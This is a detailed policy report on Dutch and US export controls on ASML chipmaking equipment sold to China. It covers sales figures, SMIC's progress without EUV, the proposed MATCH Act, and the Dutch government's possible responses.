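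On 15 November 2025 the NXT:2000i class moved from the Dutch list to the common EU list, according to the Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Staatssecretaris van Buitenlandse Zaken* (2025). The older class stayed on the Dutch list. The move hardly changed what ASML could sell, but a future Dutch government can no longer take the newer machines off the list by itself. According to a letter to parliament published by Officiële bekendmakingen, the trade minister doubted in 2023 that other member states would quickly adopt the Dutch controls, since few of them had such equipment.

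The Dutch list does not appear to have changed in 2026. In June the Netherlands joined Pax Silica, an American-led initiative to coordinate supply chains for chips and AI, but joining brought no new licence rule. *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that the trade minister lobbied against the MATCH Act on the trip to join.

The table shows the position in early December 2026.

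| Equipment | Sale to China | Service in China |
|---|---|---|
| EUV | Licence needed; ASML says it has shipped none | No machines to service, according to ASML |
| NXT:2000i and later immersion | Licence needed; ASML told customers not to expect deliveries from 2024 | Licence needed for special parts, software and technology |
| NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i immersion | Licence needed, decided case by case | Licence needed for special parts, software and technology |
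| Immersion machines with alignment worse than 2.40 nm | No Dutch licence needed | No Dutch licence needed |
| Dry DUV | No Dutch licence needed | No Dutch licence needed |
| Speed upgrades for listed immersion machines; advanced inspection tools | Licence needed since April 2025 | Depends on the part or software |

American rules can apply in every row. ASML needs a US licence to supply American goods to certain Chinese companies, and the limits on American staff still apply.

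### China's share of sales

Press reports often confuse China's share of ASML's net system sales, which include only machines, with its share of total net sales, which also include service and upgrades. For the third quarter of 2025, The Edge Singapore reported China's share as 42% of net system sales, while TrendForce reported it as 42% of total net sales.

| Year | Sales to China, including service | Share of total net sales | Share of net system sales | Main new restrictions |
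|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | €2.9bn | about 14% | about 14% | US rules of October |
| 2023 | €7.3bn | about 26% | 29% | Dutch licence for NXT:2000i and later; US reach to older immersion |
| 2024 | €10.2bn | 36.1% | 41% | Dutch licence for NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i |
| 2025 | €9.5bn | 29.1% | 33% | Inspection tools and speed upgrades |
| 2026 (expected) | about €9bn | about 20% | not given | None found |

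The 33% for 2025 comes from Caixin's *ASML Expects China Revenue Drop Following Backlog-Fueled Surge* (2026), which calls it a share of total sales, but it cannot be, because ASML's annual report gives 29.1% for total net sales. If 33% is China's share of machine sales alone, it comes to €8.1 billion and leaves about €1.4 billion for service and upgrades in China. This is close to the $1 billion to $1.5 billion in service revenue that IO+ says is usually cited. Tom's Hardware describes the 41% for 2024 as a share of units, but it also fits ASML's accounts as a share of machine revenue.

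### Why sales surged while the rules tightened

China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 8% in the first quarter of 2023 to 46% in the third, partly because ASML was filling older orders. During the chip shortage of 2021 and 2022, ASML could not build enough machines, and Chinese customers received far fewer than they had ordered. When chipmakers elsewhere postponed deliveries in 2023, ASML used the freed capacity to supply them.

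Chinese chipmakers also had good reason to buy early. The Dutch government announced its plans to restrict exports in March 2023, and ASML could deliver some of the newest immersion machines until the end of that year. This could explain the jump in sales in the third quarter, but not the further rise in 2024, after ASML had told customers not to expect those machines. Buyers may have feared that the older models would be restricted too, as they were in September 2024.

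The third cause was China's expansion of production of mature chips, the older types used in cars, appliances and industrial equipment. Chipmakers can print these with dry DUV and older immersion machines. The Chinese government was supporting new factories to make them, partly because the restrictions had shown how easily foreign supply could stop.

It is hard to tell how much of this was stockpiling. Parameter's *ASML stock surges on earnings beat while China concerns emerge* reports that Dassen, ASML's finance chief, dismissed the concern in October 2025. He is well placed to know whether machines are standing unused, since ASML's engineers normally install them, but he also has an interest in telling investors that demand will last. Even a chipmaker that installs a machine at once may have bought it years early for fear of a ban, in which case later sales would still fall.

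### A smaller share, but nearly as much money

In October 2025 ASML (2025) predicted that its sales in China would decline significantly in 2026 from their very strong level in 2024 and 2025. In January 2026 it put China's share of sales at about 20%. The share fell from 36% in the fourth quarter of 2025 to 19% in the first quarter of 2026. Caixin, in *ASML’s China Sales Slump as Export Curbs Bite* (2026), took the drop as a sign that US export controls were having a growing effect.

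The full-year figures suggest instead that China's share is falling mainly because chipmakers elsewhere are buying so much more for AI. ASML's latest forecast for 2026 is €44–45 billion in total net sales. A 20% share for China would be €8.8–9.0 billion, only 5–7% less than in 2025. The Netherlands last added scanners to the list in September 2024, and ASML reports that its DUV business in China was stronger than expected the year after.

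The €9 billion is a rough figure. On the January forecast of €34–39 billion, the same 20% would have meant €6.8–7.8 billion. *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales* (Quell, 2026) still reported around 20% in November, but that may repeat the January forecast. ASML has also underestimated China's share before. In July 2025 it expected about 25% for that year, and the result was higher on either measure.

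### Is there an EUV machine in China?

In June 2026 Bloomberg reported that Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, had told ASML's executives that an EUV machine might be operating in China. ASML denied this and said it had never shipped an EUV machine, or any part specially designed for one, to China (Gore-Langton, *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China*, 2026). The Dutch foreign ministry said it enforces the restrictions "very strictly" (NL Times, *US commerce secretary raises concerns over reports ASML machine reached China*, 2026).

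The US government made no evidence public. The Commerce Department did not answer when Bloomberg asked whether it had proof. Senior officials, speaking anonymously, said they had indications that ASML was not acting in good faith and mentioned exports of EUV-related equipment. They refused to show evidence because they considered the information too sensitive. American officials had raised similar suspicions before, also without evidence.

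ASML argues that nobody could move or run an EUV machine without its knowledge. Each one weighs about 180 tonnes and needs constant servicing, and ASML builds only a few dozen a year. This is a strong argument against the claim that China has a working machine, which would need a steady supply of parts that only ASML and its suppliers make. It is weaker against the officials' other claim, because individual parts are much easier to move than a whole machine and can be useful to engineers who want to copy them. The only public evidence on that claim is ASML's denial and the statements of unnamed officials.

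## Have the restrictions worked, and should they go further?

The restrictions have kept EUV out of Chinese chip production, but SMIC makes 7 nm chips on immersion DUV machines instead. The MATCH Act, a bill before the US Congress, would stop sales of those machines to nearly all of China and limit servicing of the ones already there. ASML and the Dutch government oppose the bill.

### What SMIC has made without EUV

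The firmest evidence comes from taking apart chips made by SMIC. In July 2022, three months before the first broad US rules, the research firm TechInsights reported a 7 nm-class SMIC chip in a Bitcoin-mining machine. In September 2023 it found a far more complex one, the Kirin 9000S, in a Huawei phone. In December 2025 it found that Huawei's Kirin 9030 was made with a denser SMIC process, called N+3. Without EUV, SMIC had to print the finest layers with immersion DUV and multi-patterning.

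TechInsights also found that N+3 was much less dense than TSMC's and Samsung's 5 nm processes, which date from 2020. TSMC began volume production at 7 nm in 2018. SMIC was therefore about five years behind when the Kirin 9000S appeared, and at least as far behind at the end of 2025, when TSMC was starting production at 2 nm.

Yield, cost and volume are much less certain, because neither SMIC nor Huawei publishes them. The *Financial Times* reported in February 2024 that SMIC charged 40% to 50% more than TSMC for its 5 nm and 7 nm processes, and that its yield was less than a third of TSMC's. If those prices are per wafer, a working chip would cost more than four times as much as one from TSMC. A year later the newspaper reported that the yield of Huawei's Ascend AI processors had risen from about 20% to close to 40%. Both reports relied on unnamed sources, and the yields may have changed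 since.

Estimates of how many Ascend processors Huawei could make in 2025 differ by a factor of two. The *Financial Times* reported that Huawei planned to make about 400,000. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the US export control office, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000. Neither number measures how many chips SMIC can print, because Huawei had also obtained a large stock of Ascend chips from TSMC through an intermediary. A shortage of advanced memory also limited output.

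The ban on EUV has probably had the largest effect. It stopped SMIC's order in 2019, the year TSMC began using the technology in volume. The limits on immersion machines have had less effect so far, because Chinese chipmakers bought so many before each rule took effect. High costs also deter Huawei less than they would most companies, since it cannot lawfully buy advanced chips from TSMC and has the Chinese government's support.

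### China's own lithography machines

Chinese companies have not yet replaced ASML even in DUV. The *Financial Times* reported in September 2025 that SMIC was testing an immersion machine from Yuliangsheng, a Shanghai start-up. A year later, Chiu judged in *Washington's Overlooked Leverage Over China's Chip Ambitions* (2026) that China's new immersion machines were still not ready for production.

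In December 2025 Reuters reported that a team in Shenzhen, including former ASML engineers, had built a prototype EUV machine. The team had completed it early that year, using some components from older ASML machines bought second-hand. The prototype filled most of a factory floor and generated EUV light, but it had not made a working chip. The government's target for working chips was 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

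These details come from unnamed sources, and nobody outside the project has published measurements of the machine's power or accuracy. Producing the light is only part of the task. ASML took six years to get from a shipped prototype to batch orders, even with Zeiss making its mirrors. Unlike ASML at the time, the Chinese team knows that the design works, but it has to find another source of optics.

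Fouquet, ASML's chief executive, said in October 2026 that Chinese makers of lithography machines had made little progress. He has good information about what Chinese factories use, but less about what a secret laboratory is doing. He also has a reason to reassure investors about competition.

### What the MATCH Act would ban

Two Republican and two Democratic senators introduced the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* in the U.S. Senate on 13 April 2026. It would impose "countrywide controls" on all immersion DUV machines, including the older ones that need no Dutch licence today. An exporter would need a licence to send one anywhere in China, and officials would refuse it as a matter of policy. The bill would exempt factories that a company based outside China, such as Samsung, owns and operates, if they already exist when the law takes effect.

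Stricter rules would apply to SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong, the memory makers CXMT and YMTC, every Chinese maker of chip equipment, and any Chinese-owned factory that produces advanced chips. Suppliers could not send them any product that has American content or contains a chip made with American technology. That would cover nearly every ASML machine and many spare parts, so these companies would lose access to dry DUV machines too. The rules would also extend to companies that have joint ventures or technology agreements with them.

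The countrywide ban could later cover dry machines too. The bill requires officials to list equipment that China cannot make at a quality comparable to the market leader's and in volumes that meet 75% of demand. A type of machine would clearly be exempt only after Chinese companies had become serious competitors in making it.

The definition of servicing covers almost everything ASML does for a customer after delivery, including installation, calibration, repair, software updates, training, remote diagnosis and advice on maintenance. The bill would require a licence for this work and, again, a policy of refusing to grant one.

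American diplomats would have 150 days to persuade allies to adopt equivalent controls. The government could extend that deadline once, by up to 90 days, for an ally that was taking "concrete, verifiable steps" towards adopting them. If an ally still had not adopted them, the Commerce Department would have to impose American controls on its equipment, either directly or by restricting essential components. In ASML's case the obvious component is Cymer's American-made light source. The US could lift its controls once the ally had introduced its own.

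The U.S. House's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), offered by Representative Michael Baumgartner, follows the same plan but is milder in several places.

| | Senate bill | House version |
|---|---|---|
| Immersion DUV | Names all immersion machines | Lists equipment by US control number; appears to include all immersion machines |
| Chipmakers under the stricter rules | SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Hua Hong, Huawei and Chinese makers of advanced chips | SMIC, CXMT and YMTC factories already under US restrictions, and makers of advanced chips |
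| Licences for machines | Policy of denial | Presumption of denial, which leaves room for exceptions |
| Licences for servicing | Policy of denial | Licence needed; standard unclear |
| Time for allies | 150 days, plus up to 90 | 240 days, plus up to 60 |
| Expiry | None | After five years |

The House version is unclear on servicing. Its main clauses require only a licence, but a later clause requires officials to certify every year that they judge servicing applications by "the same standard" as exports. That standard is a presumption of denial. If the later clause prevailed, the House version would be nearly as strict as the Senate's.

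### Where the bill stood in early December 2026

Supporters have tried to attach the MATCH Act to the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. In June, Baumgartner offered a revised text as an amendment, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (U.S. House, 2026). In the Senate, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Banks, 2026) reported in July that the managers of the defence bill would include the MATCH Act, along with two bills on AI chips.

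In August three conservative groups asked the House leadership to keep all three measures in the final bill. American Compass, one of the signatories, named only the Senate's defence bill as containing them in its summary of the letter, so the House's bill probably did not at that point. Semafor reported that the White House opposed the three bills.

On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that his was the last approval they needed, because House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include them in the defence bill. The MATCH Act was therefore on course to be in the final bill, but negotiators had not yet released the text, both chambers still had to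 vote and President Trump had to sign.

Faisal also reports that the compromise gives allies 150 days, as in the Senate bill, but softens the rule on servicing. ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines in China rather than face a ban. This resembles the main clauses of the House version, but Faisal's account is second-hand and the final wording could differ. If Trump signed the bill at the end of December, the 150 days would end in late May 2027. A full 90-day extension, if the compromise keeps it, would last until late August.

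### The case for cutting off DUV

Supporters argue that immersion DUV is the most important chipmaking equipment that China still buys and cannot make itself. SMIC uses it to make Huawei's processors, and the Senate bill links such chips to China's military. The conservative groups called it "dangerous and shortsighted" to let adversaries buy the tools they need to compete. Fouquet's remark about slow Chinese progress supports their case, because a ban does the most damage when the buyer has no substitute.

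They also want to limit servicing, because a ban on sales alone would leave hundreds of machines running. Without servicing, scanners drift out of alignment and their light sources wear out. Advanced chips would probably suffer first, because multi-patterning needs the most accurate alignment. Chiu argues that allied and American servicing is even speeding up China's work on its own machines. One plausible reason is that a factory can try out a Chinese scanner on a few layers while well-maintained ASML machines print the rest. Chiu also argues that US rules already allow a response.

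It is hard to predict how quickly production would fall. American suppliers withdrew their engineers from YMTC in October 2022, yet by early 2025 YMTC was selling denser memory chips than before. But it could still get help from companies outside the United States, and the MATCH Act is meant to stop that.

### Objections and replies

The Dutch government objects first to the bill's reach. It told Politico that such a claim over ASML's sales was unacceptable between partners, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*. *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (IO+, 2026) gives the government's reasons as sovereignty and economic risk. The bill's sponsors reply that they would prefer an agreement, which they describe in the bill as "the best and most sustainable path to alignment". But the bill fixes the outcome of the talks in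 advance, so the Dutch could choose only who issues the refusals.

The sponsors have a better answer on fairness between companies. American toolmakers lose sales when their government acts alone, as happened in October 2022. According to its text, the House version does not direct the US to adopt controls that allies fail to match in practice. For the same reason, Dutch officials can suspect the bill protects American companies as well as American security.

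ASML's main objection to the act is that a ban would speed up China's development of competing technology, as Dassen, the finance chief, told reporters in October (Zhang, 2026, *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*). Supporters can reply that China is already spending heavily to replace ASML and would continue without the act. Both points have some merit. Chinese toolmakers have government money but lack customers willing to risk production on an unproven machine. A ban would supply those customers, though the machines would still have to work. If a usable Chinese immersion scanner is a year or two away, the ban would mostly give it a market, but if it is ten years away, the ban would hold back Chinese chipmaking for much of that time.

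A related worry is that Chinese companies would take apart machines that ASML could no longer service. They could learn more from a modern immersion scanner than from older ones, and would lose little by dismantling a machine that was already idle. But China has had ASML's immersion machines for years and has still not produced an equivalent. Engineers can learn a lens's shape by taking it apart, but not how Zeiss polishes and measures it.

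China has not publicly threatened ASML with a specific response, but it condemned the three bills in July (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). China dominates the supply of gallium, germanium and the rare earths needed for magnets in ASML's machines, and has restricted exports of all of them in earlier disputes. After the Dutch government issued an order taking control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in Nijmegen, in autumn 2025, China blocked exports from the company's Chinese factory. Carmakers soon ran short of parts, and the Dutch government suspended the order in November.

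Supporters of the act can answer that giving way would let Beijing veto any future control. That is a reason for governments to build up other supplies of these materials, but they could not do so in 150 days. The Netherlands could also face retaliation for a law it opposed.

### What ASML would lose

IO+ estimates that up to $9 billion of ASML's sales are at risk. That is close to all of ASML's expected sales in China in 2026, which are about €9 billion. If the split matches 2025's, roughly €1.5 billion of this will come from service and upgrades and €7.5 billion from machines. ASML could sell the machines to other customers, but it cannot move the service work, because the scanners are already in Chinese factories.

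| Share of the machines sold elsewhere | Lost machine sales | Lost service | Total | Share of 2026 sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | €7.5bn | €1.5bn | €9.0bn | 20% |
| Half | €3.8bn | €1.5bn | €5.3bn | 12% |
| All | €0 | €1.5bn | €1.5bn | 3% |

These are upper estimates for each case because they assume that ASML loses all its business in China. The act exempts existing foreign-owned factories and would still let some Chinese chipmakers buy dry machines. A licence system for servicing could also preserve part of the service revenue.

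Since ASML expects to be short of machines through 2028, it would probably find other buyers for many of the immersion models. But China matters far more to the DUV business than to ASML as a whole. In 2025 Chinese customers accounted for about €8.1 billion, or 63%, of the €12.9 billion ASML earned from DUV machines and inspection equipment. The share is probably closer to 45% in 2026, assuming EUV machines sell at last year's average price. New factories for AI chips need immersion scanners as well as EUV ones, but they are unlikely to take all the dry machines that Chinese makers of mature chips buy.

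ASML could therefore manage the loss during the AI boom but would find the orders much harder to replace in a downturn. Fouquet expects new factories in China to support demand in 2027 and beyond, according to Zhang. ASML would lose that steadier source of orders just as it was adding capacity.

### What the Dutch government can do

So far the Dutch government has relied on persuasion. Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, the trade minister, was already lobbying against the bill when the Netherlands joined the Pax Silica chip pact in June. Membership gives the Dutch another place to argue their case but no legal protection, because neither version of the bill exempts members. By late November the Dutch parliament was backing the government and ASML, according to The Hague Insider's *Netherlands draws red line over US MATCH Act* (2026). Faisal's *Dutch PM to Press Trump on MATCH Act* (2026) reports that Prime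 Minister Rob Jetten called the bill "disproportionate and unacceptable" and said he would raise it with Trump at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

Lobbying may have helped to soften the servicing rule, although American toolmakers, which also maintain machines in China, had the same interest. Lobbying could still affect how the Commerce Department writes the regulations and how readily it grants licences. The White House's earlier opposition suggests Trump's officials might use any discretion the final text leaves them.

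The European Union has stronger measures, which the European Commission would have to initiate. Its Anti-Coercion Instrument, in force since December 2023, allows tariffs and other restrictions against a country that uses trade measures to force a policy on a member state. The MATCH Act fits that description fairly well, since it threatens controls on Dutch goods unless the Netherlands changes its rules. But the Commission can take four months to examine a case, and a qualified majority of member states must then agree that coercion has occurred. Talks are also required before any countermeasure, so the procedure could easily take longer than the 150 days. Other member states would also have to risk a trade dispute with the US largely for one Dutch company.

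The EU could instead use its blocking statute, which forbids European companies to obey foreign laws that the EU has listed. ASML would then break European law if it obeyed the US, but defying the US could lose it the Cymer light sources that its machines need.

The remaining option is the one the Dutch chose in 2024, when they took over the licensing from the US. The Netherlands could adopt controls close to the American ones and bargain over servicing, mature chips and the treatment of existing customers. It would keep control of the licensing, but the US could reimpose its own controls within 60 days of deciding that the Dutch had materially weakened theirs.
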